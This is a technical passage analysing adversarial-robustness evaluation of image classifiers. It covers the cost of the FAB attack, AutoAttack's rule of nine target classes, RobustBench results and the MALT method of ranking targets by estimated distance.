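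With nine classes and 224 by 224 images, the Jacobian takes up 5.4 MB per image, compared with 602 MB for ImageNet-1K. The attack also needs only nine rows per iteration instead of a thousand. So the experiments tested FAB with many input values, d, but few classes, K.

The grouping also makes it easier to choose the nearest class. Turning a photograph of one dog breed into another does not change the label, so an attack has to reach a different kind of animal, and there are only eight others to compare. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well FAB would choose among 999 competing classes, many of them close together.

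### What one iteration really takes

Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, plus three forward passes per run for the final search. Their formula does not include the number of classes, K, although they warn later in the paper that the Jacobian takes more time and memory as K grows. The formula counts the whole Jacobian as one backward pass, which is correct only when counting software calls. If each row counts as one backward pass, an iteration on ImageNet-1K takes 1,002 passes instead of three.

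Even with nine or ten classes, the running times suggest that the formula undercounts the computation in an iteration of FAB. On Restricted ImageNet, FAB took 2,268 seconds for 50 images, with ten runs of 100 iterations each, which is 45 milliseconds per iteration and image. PGD took 4,738 seconds for the same images at five perturbation limits, with ten runs of 150 iterations at each limit, which is 12.6 milliseconds per iteration and image. An iteration of FAB took 3.6 times as long as one of PGD, while the formula predicts 1.5 times. The ratios on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were 3.2 and 2.8. The projections account for some of the extra time, but Croce and Hein say that projections take much less time than the passes except in shallow networks. Most of the extra time therefore probably comes from the additional rows of the Jacobian.

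This affects the comparison with PGD. Croce and Hein gave PGD 1.5 times as many iterations so that both attacks would have the same budget. But at any single perturbation limit on Restricted ImageNet, FAB took 2.4 times as long as PGD. FAB saves time there only if the evaluator wants results at three or more limits, because one FAB run covers all of them.

### One target at a time

The targeted version of FAB fixes a target class t at the start of a run instead of searching for the nearest class. At every iteration, it projects onto the linearised boundary between t and the current class. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. The targeted version computes only the gradient of one logit difference, which takes one backward pass regardless of the number of classes, and it stores one gradient per image instead of K.

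The first run targets the wrong class with the highest logit for the original image. Further runs target the classes with the next-highest logits and replace the random restarts of the standard version. The attack accepts any misclassification, not only one into the target class.

The table shows the number of gradients computed for one image over 100 iterations. It compares a single run of the full version with targeted runs towards nine classes, the number Croce and Hein use in AutoAttack.

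| Dataset | Full version, one run | Nine targets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 900 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 900 |
| ImageNet-1K | 100,000 | 900 |
| ImageNet-21K | 2,184,100 | 900 |

Each iteration also takes two forward passes in either version, which reduces the saving somewhat. On ImageNet-1K, the full version takes 100,200 passes per image, and the targeted version takes 2,700 with nine targets. At 1,000 passes per second, attacking 1,000 images takes about 28 hours with the full version and 45 minutes with the targeted one. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the nine targeted runs don't save time, because they take 2,700 passes per image and the full version takes 1,200.

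Measurements confirm the figure of 2,700. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) counted the passes of each attack in AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Against one network, targeted FAB added an average of 1,850 passes per image. It ran only on the 67.8% of images that had survived the earlier attacks, so it used about 2,730 passes per image attacked. This number was almost the same for the other two networks without obfuscated gradients. FAB succeeded on at most one more image in a thousand, but two variants of PGD had already failed on the images it attacked.

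### What a fixed target gives up

The full version of FAB can change which class it treats as nearest from step to step, whereas a targeted run keeps the class it started with. Melamed and colleagues call the full version's approach step-wise targeting and note that DeepFool does the same. Changing the class is useful because boundaries curve, so a class that seems far away at the original image may be the nearest after a few steps.

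In the three-class example, a run towards the runner-up, B, finds a change of length 2. Repeated backward steps and new attempts never lead this run to C, which is only half as far away. A second run towards C finds the shorter change, but only if C is among the targets. A better ranking of the targets, such as the one Melamed and colleagues propose, would help in choosing classes, but the target would still be fixed for the whole run.

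Accepting any misclassification only partly makes up for this. If a run towards t crosses into another class, FAB stores that image as a success. But its later steps still aim at t, so it does not search for the closest point on the other class's boundary.

FAB could restrict the classes without fixing the target by comparing the same nine candidates at every iteration, as DeepFool's shortlist does. It would follow a single path, moving towards the nearest of the nine at each step. A run of 100 iterations would again need 900 gradients, but only 200 forward passes. Croce and Hein describe no such version. Their targeted version uses the 900 gradients to follow nine separate paths for 100 iterations each. Separate paths may well work better, since choosing the nearest class at each step can lead to a longer route overall. On robust CIFAR-10 networks, nine targeted runs usually did better than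 five runs of the full version, as the next section describes.

### FAB in current code

Croce and Hein's repository for FAB directs users to a newer PyTorch version. Torchattacks also includes FAB, in code that closely follows AutoAttack's.

For the full version, Torchattacks allocates an array for all K gradients and fills it with one backward pass per class over the whole batch. It then subtracts the current class's gradient from every row, which creates a second array of the same size. On ImageNet-1K the two arrays take up 1.2 GB per image, so a batch of 20 needs 24 GB, plus memory for the activations.

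This full version is the default, so running FAB on ImageNet with the default settings is slow or causes an out-of-memory error, whereas most DeepFool code skips 990 classes without warning. However, FAB runs only 10 iterations by default, compared with 100 in Croce and Hein's experiments.

In the targeted version, the code picks each image's target class by that class's rank in the original logits. It sums the logit differences over the batch, so one backward pass computes the gradients for all images, even if their targets differ.

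In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) found an implementation that computes the gradients of the two logits separately and then subtracts them. For nine targets, this would take 1,800 backward passes instead of 900.

Torchattacks uses nine targets by default because its setting for the number of classes is 10. Setting it to 1,000 for ImageNet gives 999 targeted runs. With 100 iterations each, these need 99,900 gradients, almost as many as the full version, although they use far less memory.

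The code also differs from the published algorithm in two ways. It omits the final search, so its changes may be slightly larger than necessary. It also stops trying targets on an image once it finds a change within the user's limit. This saves time and does not affect robust accuracy at that limit. If the first target succeeds, the image needs only 100 gradients instead of 900. But a later target might have produced a smaller change, so an evaluator who wants the minimum norm, or robust accuracy at several limits, has to run the targets separately and keep the smallest change for each image.

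Limits on computation can also distort a comparison of attacks. Cinà and colleagues allow each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and FAB is not among their top five attacks in any norm on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. On ImageNet-1K, that budget would not cover two iterations of the full version of FAB. They also dropped some weaker implementations before the ImageNet tests, so FAB may not have been tested there. The CIFAR-10 result is more informative, because 2,000 passes allow about 166 iterations on that dataset, more than FAB normally uses.

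## AutoAttack and the choice of nine target classes

Targeted FAB needs a list of target classes. When Croce and Hein included the attack in AutoAttack, they set the number of targets to nine for every dataset. AutoAttack is now the standard test of robust classifiers, so many published robust accuracies on ImageNet depend on that number. Earlier work chose ImageNet targets in other ways.

### The least likely class and random targets

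In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability. An attack that only lowers the correct class's score may change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another, which they considered an uninteresting mistake. The least likely class usually looks nothing like the correct one, so their attack might cause a dog to be classified as an airplane. The attack needs one forward pass to find the target and one backward pass per step, whatever the number of classes.

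On an undefended ImageNet network, this attack made most images lose their correct label even at fairly small perturbation limits. But it is a poor way to measure the robustness of a defended network, because the least likely class is probably among the hardest to reach. If the attack fails, the boundary with another class may still be much nearer.

Carlini and Wagner reported three cases for each attack: a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. Finding the easiest and the hardest means targeting every wrong class. To save time on ImageNet, they targeted only 100 random classes out of the thousand and took the easiest and hardest of those.

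If an attacker draws n of the 999 wrong classes at random, the chance that the easiest class is among them is n/999. When all 999 are ranked from easiest to hardest, the undrawn classes fall into n + 1 gaps before, between and after the drawn ones, and each gap holds the same number of classes on average. The easiest drawn class therefore has an average rank of 1,000/(n + 1).

| Random targets | Chance of including the easiest class | Average rank of the easiest target tried |
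|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 500 |
| 9 | 0.9% | 100 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.9 |
| 500 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 999 | 100% | 1 |

With 100 targets, there is also a 39% chance that the sample contains none of the nine easiest classes. How much this inflates the measured distance depends on how quickly distances grow with rank. The sample also underestimates the distance for the hardest case, because its hardest target ranks about tenth from the end on average.

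### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, describe how AutoAttack runs its four attacks one after another, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to change:

1. Auto-PGD (APGD), a variant of PGD, on the cross-entropy loss and without a target.
2. APGD on a targeted loss, with one run towards each of nine classes.
3. Targeted FAB, with one run towards each of nine classes.
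4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the classifier's scores but no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

Each run of the first three attacks takes 100 iterations.

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, which can strongly affect the result. APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation limit and periodically checks whether to halve it. In a run of 100 iterations, it does this after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and that check did not change the step size. After each halving, it continues from the best image found so far. Each update also includes a quarter of the previous movement as momentum.

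The user therefore only has to choose the number of iterations. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended networks, using the untargeted form of the loss described below. The networks' robust accuracy averaged 50.5% under the best version of PGD and 48.5% under APGD.

### The targeted loss

Large logits can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish, as the CIFAR-10 network in the previous section showed. Croce and Hein avoid this with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. Write z_y for the correct class's logit and z_(1), z_(2), z_(3) and so on for all the logits in descending order. The untargeted loss, which the attack tries to increase, is

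−(z_y − highest other logit) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change this ratio. The targeted version uses the logit of the target class t in the numerator and changes the denominator:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

The denominator has to change because the target class may have the third-largest logit. With the old denominator, the loss would then be −(z_y − z_t)/(z_y − z_t), which is always −1, so its gradient would be zero. Using the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits avoids this but requires a classifier with at least four classes.

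One backward pass gives the gradient, which is a weighted sum of a few rows of the Jacobian. Let r be the logit gap to the target divided by the denominator. As long as the image still has its correct label, the weights are, up to a positive factor:

- r − 1 for the correct class
- 1 for the target
- −r/2 for each of the classes in third and fourth place

A class that fills two of these roles gets the sum of its weights.

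If the target is the runner-up, r is at most 1 and the correct class's weight is negative or zero. If the target ranks fifth or lower, r is at least 1 and the correct class's weight is zero or positive. Suppose the four highest logits are 10, 9, 8 and 7 and the target's is 5. The gap is 5 and the denominator 2.5, so r is 2. The weights are 1 for the correct class, 1 for the target and −1 for each of the classes ranked third and fourth. Raising the correct class's logit then increases the loss as fast as raising the target's does, although only raising the target's brings the attack closer to success.

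This follows from the formula, not from an experiment, and the loss evidently works well enough in practice for AutoAttack's nine targets. But the problem grows with r, so it could hamper an attack on classes much further down the ranking. The plain difference z_t − z_y avoids this problem because its gradient is always the target's row minus the correct class's row.

### Nine of nine, or nine of 999

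AutoAttack ranks the wrong classes by their logits at the original image and keeps the nine highest. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so AutoAttack keeps them all. It keeps 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100, 9 of 999 on ImageNet-1K and 9 of 21,840 on ImageNet-21K.

Ranking by logit is probably much better than choosing at random. Nine random classes would include the easiest class to target only 0.9% of the time. Even Carlini and Wagner's 100 random classes include it only 10% of the time, so the nine highest-scoring classes are a better choice if they include it more often than that. For a photograph of a sled dog, the nine highest-scoring classes are likely to be mostly other dogs. AutoAttack's figures for ImageNet therefore probably include many of the mistakes that Kurakin and colleagues considered uninteresting.

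The table counts the passes for an image that survives all four attacks. FAB takes two forward passes per iteration and three more for the final search in each run.

| Attack | Backward passes | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 |
| APGD, nine targets | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, nine targets | 900 | 1,827 |
| Square Attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| Total | 1,900 | 7,827 |

The total of 9,727 passes does not depend on the number of classes. At 1,000 passes per second, they take about 10 seconds. If both targeted attacks tried all 999 wrong classes of ImageNet-1K, an image that survived would need about 508,000 passes, or eight and a half minutes.

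Most images need fewer passes. Croce and Hein attacked an ImageNet ResNet-50 that labelled 634 of 1,000 images correctly. APGD on the cross-entropy loss left 310 of them correctly labelled, and APGD with nine targets left 277. By these figures, the whole evaluation takes at most about 2.8 million passes, or 47 minutes at the same speed.

After all four attacks, 276 images kept their correct label, so the other three attacks together succeeded on only one image that targeted APGD had not. The result for this network therefore depends almost entirely on one attack and its nine targets. Targeted FAB does little to check the choice of classes, because it selects its targets by the same rule. The other two attacks have no target and could in principle reach any class, but they are weaker on this network, leaving robust accuracies of 31.0% and 46.8% when run alone.

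### The comparison of 2020

Croce and Hein justified the use of targets by comparing targeted and untargeted versions of APGD and FAB. The untargeted versions used five random starts, and the targeted versions ran once towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

Targeted APGD reduced robust accuracy more than untargeted APGD in 35 of 36 cases across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Targeted FAB beat untargeted FAB in 29 of 32 cases, all on CIFAR-10, tied in two and did worse in one. On the 24 CIFAR-10 networks tested at the 8/255 limit, using targets lowered robust accuracy by a further 4.2 points on average for APGD and 0.9 for FAB. The difference for APGD was above 11 points on three of these networks.

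FAB probably gained less because its untargeted version already compares all the classes at every iteration. Its result is still more impressive than APGD's, because its nine targeted runs on CIFAR-10 compute only 900 gradients per image, while five untargeted runs compute 5,000. APGD's targeted version computed more gradients than its untargeted version, 900 against 500, so the extra iterations may explain some of its advantage.

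On MNIST, the untargeted versions usually did better. Targeted APGD left a higher robust accuracy than untargeted APGD on six of nine networks, and targeted FAB did worse than its untargeted version on eight. Croce and Hein still used the targeted versions in AutoAttack, because Square Attack is stronger than either of them on MNIST.

Targeted attacks lowered the ResNet-50's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 32.0% to 27.7%. Three pairs of networks from the same developers allow a rough comparison between small and large numbers of classes. The last column gives the fall in robust accuracy as a share of the robust accuracy under untargeted attacks.

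| Source of the networks | Dataset and norm | APGD, untargeted | APGD, nine targets | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness library | CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 52.65% | 49.32% | 6.3% |
| Robustness library | ImageNet, l-infinity | 32.0% | 27.7% | 13.4% |
| Robustness library | CIFAR-10, l2 | 70.20% | 69.24% | 1.4% |
| Robustness library | ImageNet, l2 | 30.9% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 56.96% | 54.94% | 3.5% |
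| Hendrycks and colleagues | CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 31.66% | 28.48% | 10.0% |

In each pair, using target classes helped more on the dataset with more classes, even though nine targets are only a small fraction of those classes. The number of classes may not be the only reason. The networks with more classes are also less robust, so more of the images on which the untargeted attack fails may lie close to a decision boundary.

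The size of the Jacobian kept Croce and Hein from running full FAB on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. They could still have done a small test, since five runs on each of 100 ImageNet images would take about 14 hours at 1,000 passes per second.

The comparison supports using nine targets instead of none, but testing whether nine are enough on ImageNet would require a comparison with longer lists.

### Why targets help with only ten classes

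On CIFAR-10, the nine targets include every wrong class, so their advantage there must have another explanation. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) had already given one in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. Their MultiTargeted attack runs PGD on the plain difference z_t − z_y and changes the target with each restart. It can also restrict the targets to the T highest-scoring wrong classes, as AutoAttack later did with T = 9.

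An example similar to theirs shows how an untargeted attack can go wrong. Suppose a linear classifier has one input value, which the attack can change by any δ between −1 and 1. The current class is A, and the other two logits relative to A's are

B: −1 + 0.5δ

C: −1.2 − 1.5δ

At δ = 0, B is the runner-up, so an untargeted attack that raises the highest wrong logit increases δ. It ends at δ = 1, where B is still 0.5 below A, and fails. A targeted run towards C decreases δ and succeeds once δ is below −0.8. A random starting point helps the untargeted attack only if it lies below −0.1, where C's logit is higher than B's. This happens with probability 45% for one start and 70% for at least one of two. Running one targeted attack towards each of B and C always succeeds, because the run towards C does.

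Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes and a single input. When a successful change existed, untargeted PGD with two starts found one 96.2% of the time, but this fell to 92.4% when only one of the two wrong classes was within reach. Robust networks probably resemble the second case, because few classes are within reach of their images.

They also prove that, for a linear classifier and a convex set of permitted changes, one run towards each wrong class always finds the best attack. Each logit difference is linear, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck below its maximum. The highest of several logit differences can have more than one peak, and the starting point then determines which peak the attack reaches.

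The guarantee requires K − 1 runs, one for each wrong class. AutoAttack's nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leave out 990 on ImageNet. Even for a linear classifier, the only reachable class could be one of those 990.

Real networks are not linear, but those trained on adversarial examples often behave almost linearly close to an image. Gowal and colleagues compared untargeted PGD with MultiTargeted on three such networks, giving both attacks the same number of gradient steps. They tuned the untargeted attack for each network, but not MultiTargeted.

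| Network | Steps per image | Robust accuracy, untargeted PGD | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES training | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, standard adversarial training | 1.8 million | 88.21% | 88.43% |

Because the budgets are equal, extra computation cannot explain the CIFAR-10 results. Gowal and colleagues attribute the reversal on MNIST to the network, which is far from linear around its images. An attack on this network can get stuck even with the right target, so the attack benefits more from many random starts. On a smaller MNIST network that behaved more linearly, MultiTargeted did better. The same nonlinearity could also explain why targets did not help on MNIST in Croce and Hein's comparison.

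Varying the loss may itself strengthen an attack. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested PGD runs that switch from one untargeted loss to another partway through. Combining cross-entropy with a logit-gap loss in this way lowered robust accuracy by 1.1 to 1.4 points on average compared with a single loss. Some of the benefit of nine targeted runs may therefore come from using nine different losses rather than from targeting particular classes.

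On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues attacked three networks at a large perturbation limit of 16/255. MultiTargeted beat untargeted PGD with the same number of steps on all three, even when it targeted only the two highest-scoring classes. Restricting an attack to a few well-chosen targets therefore saves time and can also be more effective than untargeted runs with the same budget.

Using targets also changed the comparison between two of the three networks, a standard ResNet-152 and a version with added layers that remove noise from the features. The denoising version looked more robust under untargeted PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues suggest that attacks could reach fewer classes on the denoising version, which makes untargeted PGD more likely to miss them.

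### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench still uses AutoAttack as its standard evaluation, with the usual l-infinity limit of 4/255 for ImageNet. The project page, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives an example command that evaluates an ImageNet model on 5,000 images. The published figures are all multiples of 0.02%, or one image in 5,000, which is consistent with that sample size.

As of May 2026, the highest figure in the page's ImageNet table is 59.68%, for a large Swin transformer. At that rate, 2,984 images were still classified correctly after all four attacks. Running the attacks on those images takes about 29 million passes, or eight hours at 1,000 passes per second. The table omits some strong models. For example, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a vision transformer that exceeded the previous record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points.

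In 2020, AutoAttack reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy to 27.6%, while the table lists the same model at 29.22%. The 2020 test used 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the difference in samples is enough to explain the gap.

RobustBench also accepts results from other attacks and shows the lowest robust accuracy found for each model in a separate column. Its CIFAR-10 leaderboard for l-infinity attacks lists 11 models for which a combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack alone. The differences range from 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points, or 1 to 13 of the 10,000 test images. Additional target classes cannot explain these differences, because AutoAttack already targets all nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10. Extra restarts, more steps or the different loss are more likely causes.

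On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack leaves out 90 of the 99 wrong classes. For two models there, RobustBench lists lower figures, which it attributes to MALT, an attack that ranks the classes differently and is described in the next section. The differences are again small, at 0.01 and 0.06 points.

Newer evaluations still use about nine targets. Scionis and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, for example, uses the same rule. The RobustBench team wrote in 2020 that they would replace AutoAttack if another attack with no parameters to tune consistently did better on many models with a similar amount of computation. Extending the list to all 999 classes would not meet the condition on computation, because it takes about 52 times as many passes for each image that survives.

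AutoAttack warns the user if Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. The warning is meant to detect networks with misleading gradients. It would reveal a badly chosen list of targets only if Square Attack happened to reach one of the classes missing from the list. AutoAttack has no separate check for a badly chosen list.

The two best models in RobustBench's ImageNet table are 0.12 points apart, which is six images out of 5,000. If the attack on nine target classes misses a few more vulnerable images on one model than on the other, their ranking could be wrong.

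## MALT: ranking the classes by estimated distance

AutoAttack picks its nine target classes by logit alone, so it can miss a nearby class whose logit is low but whose gradient is steep. MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting), which Melamed and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead estimates the distance to each of 100 candidate classes and attacks the nine with the smallest estimates. It computes these distances only once, at the original image, whereas DeepFool and the full version of FAB recompute them at every step. This makes even a full Jacobian practical on ImageNet.

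### From 100 candidates to nine targets

MALT has four steps:

1. It runs the image through the classifier and keeps the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits.
2. For each of these classes, it computes the gradient of the logit gap and from it the linearised distance.
3. It sorts the classes by this distance and keeps the nine nearest.
4. It runs APGD towards the nine classes one after another, with the targeted DLR loss and 100 iterations each, and stops as soon as one run succeeds.

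Each gradient in the second step takes one backward pass. An image that survives all nine runs takes 1,900 passes, only 100 of them for the ranking. Estimating gradient norms with less computation, as described in the section on time and memory, would therefore reduce MALT's total computation very little.

Ranking by estimated distance helps when the classes within reach have low logits. In the two ImageNet examples from the first section, the successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. An attack that tries classes in order of logit would need 18 targeted runs, or 3,600 passes, to reach the first and 52 runs, or 10,400 passes, to reach the second. MALT reached both classes within its limit of nine runs.

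### The lemma and its missing absolute value

The ranking rests on a lemma about linear classifiers. For an input of class c, the lemma states that the shortest l2 step that changes the label goes straight towards the boundary with one particular class. This is the class k with the smallest value of

(logit k − logit c) / ‖row k − row c‖₂

The idea is correct, but the printed formula has the wrong sign. Class c has the highest logit, so every other class has a negative score, and the farthest class has the smallest. In the three-class example, B scores −2 and C scores −1, so the lemma as printed gives B as the nearest class, although C is nearer. Taking the absolute value of the numerator corrects this.

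Melamed and colleagues leave out the absolute value because, they say, the difference between the logits has to be positive, but that is true only after a successful attack, not at the original image. The same mistake reverses the step in the lemma. For class C, the lemma gives the step (0.8, −0.6), which widens the logit gap from 3 to 6, instead of (−0.8, 0.6). The lemma also leaves out the constants that a linear classifier adds to its logits, although they are part of the gap.

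The algorithm uses the complete logits, including the constants. Its ranking is correct if it sorts the negative scores from highest to lowest. The code almost certainly does this, since the reverse order would target the nine farthest of 100 classes, and that attack would hardly have matched AutoAttack.

A mismatch of norms may matter more in practice. The lemma uses the l2 norm, but all the experiments limit the l-infinity norm of the perturbation, for which the right divisor is the l1 norm of the gradient difference. Dividing by the l1 norm can rank the classes differently from dividing by the l2 norm, as the first section showed. Melamed and colleagues do not compare the two, although this would be easy because both norms can be computed from the same 100 gradients.

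### Does the ranking still hold after the image has changed?

A ranking computed at the original image is useful only if the gradients stay roughly the same on the way to the adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues distinguish three scales. Very close to an image, a network with ReLU activations, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero, is exactly linear because no neuron switches on or off. Far from the image, it is highly non-linear. Between these is the scale they call mesoscopic, which is the typical distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. They assume that the gradient changes by only a small fraction of its norm over this distance.

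They prove a version of this for a network with a single output and one hidden layer of m neurons. The training images must lie in a flat subspace of s dimensions within the d-dimensional space of all inputs, and the attack must move at right angles to that subspace. Training may change only the first layer. For any step of l2 length up to R, the part of the gradient at right angles to the subspace then changes by at most

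20 · L · R · (√(log(m/δ) / (d − s)) + log(1/δ) / m)

with probability above 1 − δ over the random initial weights. L limits how quickly the slope of the activation function can change. A second theorem shows that this part of the gradient has a norm of at least

β · √(1 − 2·√(log(1/δ) / d))

where β is the smallest slope of the activation function. If m and d − s grow in proportion to d, and R grows sufficiently more slowly than √d, the change becomes negligible compared with the gradient itself.

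The proof works because training leaves part of the network random. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only by adding multiples of training images, so the weights' components at right angles to the subspace keep their random initial values. When the image moves in those directions, the effects of many neurons largely cancel.

The conditions rule out ReLU networks, because the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero and is zero for negative inputs. Melamed and colleagues explain that, without a minimum slope, the gradient could be close to zero, which would make the comparison meaningless. They suggest that stronger assumptions about the data, such as images drawn from a Gaussian distribution, could replace the conditions on the activation function.

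The bound is also too loose to show that the gradient changes little on ImageNet images. Suppose L and β are both 1, m equals d, s is negligible, δ is 1% and R is 6.1, the l2 norm of a change of 4/255 to every value of an ImageNet image. The gradient's norm is then at least 0.99, but the first theorem allows the gradient to change by up to 1.28, more than its length. The theorem still describes how the change scales with the number of inputs.

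The ranking may also change when each gradient stays nearly constant, because it depends on differences between gradients. In the three-class example, the rows of A and B have norms of about 2.4 and 2.1, but their difference has a norm of only 0.5. If each row changed by 10%, the norm of the difference could end up anywhere between about 0.05 and 0.95, and the estimated distance between the two classes could change several times over.

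Melamed and colleagues also measured how much the gradient changed on two robust networks, a Swin-L transformer for ImageNet and a WideResNet for CIFAR-100. They moved each test image in 100 small steps, up to the usual l-infinity limit. The gradient hardly changed when the steps were in random directions. When they were in the gradient's direction, each step changed it little, but the changes added up and varied a lot between images.

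The average change was about the same on both datasets, although an ImageNet image has 49 times as many input values. Melamed and colleagues take this as support for their assumption, but by their definition the relative change should shrink towards zero as d grows, and two different networks cannot establish a trend. Their steps along the gradient were probably also shorter than those of a real attack, because they scaled the gradient so that its largest entry reached the limit. This leaves most pixels nearly unchanged, while an l-infinity attack usually moves most pixels by a large part of the limit.

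In another experiment, Melamed and colleagues compared the logits along the way to adversarial examples with a linear prediction from the original image. The curves looked similar for the images shown, though the logits looked less linear for the image whose successful target ranked 52nd. They suspect that networks are generally less linear around images that are hard to attack. If so, the linear estimate is least reliable on the images where AutoAttack fails and a better ranking could help.

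The attacks provide more direct evidence for the ranking. On Swin-L, a larger share of MALT's successes came from the first target in its list than in an otherwise identical attack that ranked classes by logit. The estimated distance therefore predicts success better than the logit does, even if the estimates are inaccurate.

### The gains in numbers of images

Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack on nine robust networks from RobustBench, with an l-infinity limit of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100. The sizes of their timing samples imply that they used 5,000 ImageNet images and 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, so one ImageNet image accounts for 0.02 percentage points. For CIFAR-100, the table also gives the first author of the work that produced each network.

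| Dataset | Network | AutoAttack | MALT | Additional images | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 59.90% | 59.84% | 3 | 5.2 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 58.88% | 58.82% | 3 | 5.2 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L+ | 57.96% | 57.94% | 1 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | Swin-B | 56.56% | 56.54% | 1 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B+ | 56.52% | 56.48% | 2 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wang, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 42.66% | 1 | 3.9 |
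| CIFAR-100 | Cui, WideResNet-28-10 | 39.18% | 39.18% | 0 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wang, WideResNet-28-10 | 38.83% | 38.79% | 4 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gowal, WideResNet-70-16 | 36.88% | 36.81% | 7 | 3.4 |

According to Melamed and colleagues, MALT succeeded on every image on which AutoAttack did, plus ten more across the five ImageNet networks and twelve more across the four CIFAR-100 networks. These gains do not change the ranking of the networks.

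The ImageNet comparison is fairer than the CIFAR-100 one because Melamed and colleagues ran both attacks themselves. For CIFAR-100, they took AutoAttack's figures from the RobustBench website. They ran MALT five times on each network because APGD's random starting points make its results vary, and they kept the best result, which gave MALT more chances than AutoAttack. To limit this effect, they counted an additional image only if MALT's successful target was outside the nine classes with the highest logits.

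### Where the speed and the extra successes come from

MALT differs from AutoAttack in ranking the classes by distance and in leaving out the untargeted APGD, FAB and Square Attack. Results on Swin-L make it possible to separate the effects of these two changes. The pass counts in the table are for an image that survives the whole attack.

| Attack on Swin-L | Ranking of targets | Passes | Robust accuracy | Images still correct |
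|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AutoAttack | logit | 9,727 | 59.90% | 2,995 |
| APGD with DLR loss | logit | 1,800 | 59.94% | 2,997 |
| APGD with DLR loss (MALT) | distance, 100 classes | 1,900 | 59.84% | 2,992 |
| APGD with DLR loss | distance, all classes | 2,799 | 59.84% | 2,992 |
| APGD with cross-entropy loss | distance, 100 classes | 1,900 | 60.52% | 3,026 |
| FAB | distance, 100 classes | 2,827 | 60.64% | 3,032 |

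All of the speed-up comes from leaving out AutoAttack's other attacks. The full AutoAttack takes 5.4 times as many passes as targeted APGD with AutoAttack's own nine classes, which takes 1,800. Targeted APGD fails on only two images that AutoAttack succeeds on. With the new ranking, the same APGD takes 100 more passes than with the logit ranking and succeeds on five more images. Melamed and colleagues isolate the effect of the ranking on only this one of the nine networks.

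MALT can be slower than AutoAttack on easy images. If the first attack in AutoAttack succeeds, the image needs about 200 passes, while MALT needs about 300, of which 100 are for the ranking. This partly explains the smaller speed-up on CIFAR-100, where the attacks succeed on a larger share of the images. Comparing pass counts also assumes that forward and backward passes take the same time. If a backward pass took twice as long, the ratio for a surviving image would fall from 5.1 to 4.0, because most of AutoAttack's passes are forward passes.

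The choice of attack and loss mattered more than the ranking. With the same ranking, switching from the DLR loss to cross-entropy reduced the number of successfully attacked images by 34, while switching back to the logit ranking reduced it by five. FAB succeeded on 40 fewer images than APGD. Melamed and colleagues give no result for FAB with the logit ranking on this network, so it is unclear whether the distance ranking helped FAB.

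On Swin-L, scoring all the classes instead of 100 gave exactly the same robust accuracy, so the shortlist of 100 apparently lost nothing. Scoring all the classes requires the full Jacobian, though only at the original image. But the attack still ran towards only nine classes, chosen by the same linear estimate, so the result does not show that nine are enough. An evaluator could test this by running APGD towards all 999 wrong classes on 300 of the 2,992 surviving images. This would take about 60 million passes, or 17 hours at 1,000 passes per second.

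### Leaving out the gradient-free attack

Some defences make a network's gradients useless to an attacker without making the network robust, a problem known as gradient masking. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack partly to catch such cases. MALT depends on gradients both to rank the classes and to attack them. If a defence produces random gradients, MALT may rank a class as near only because its gradient happens to have a large norm.

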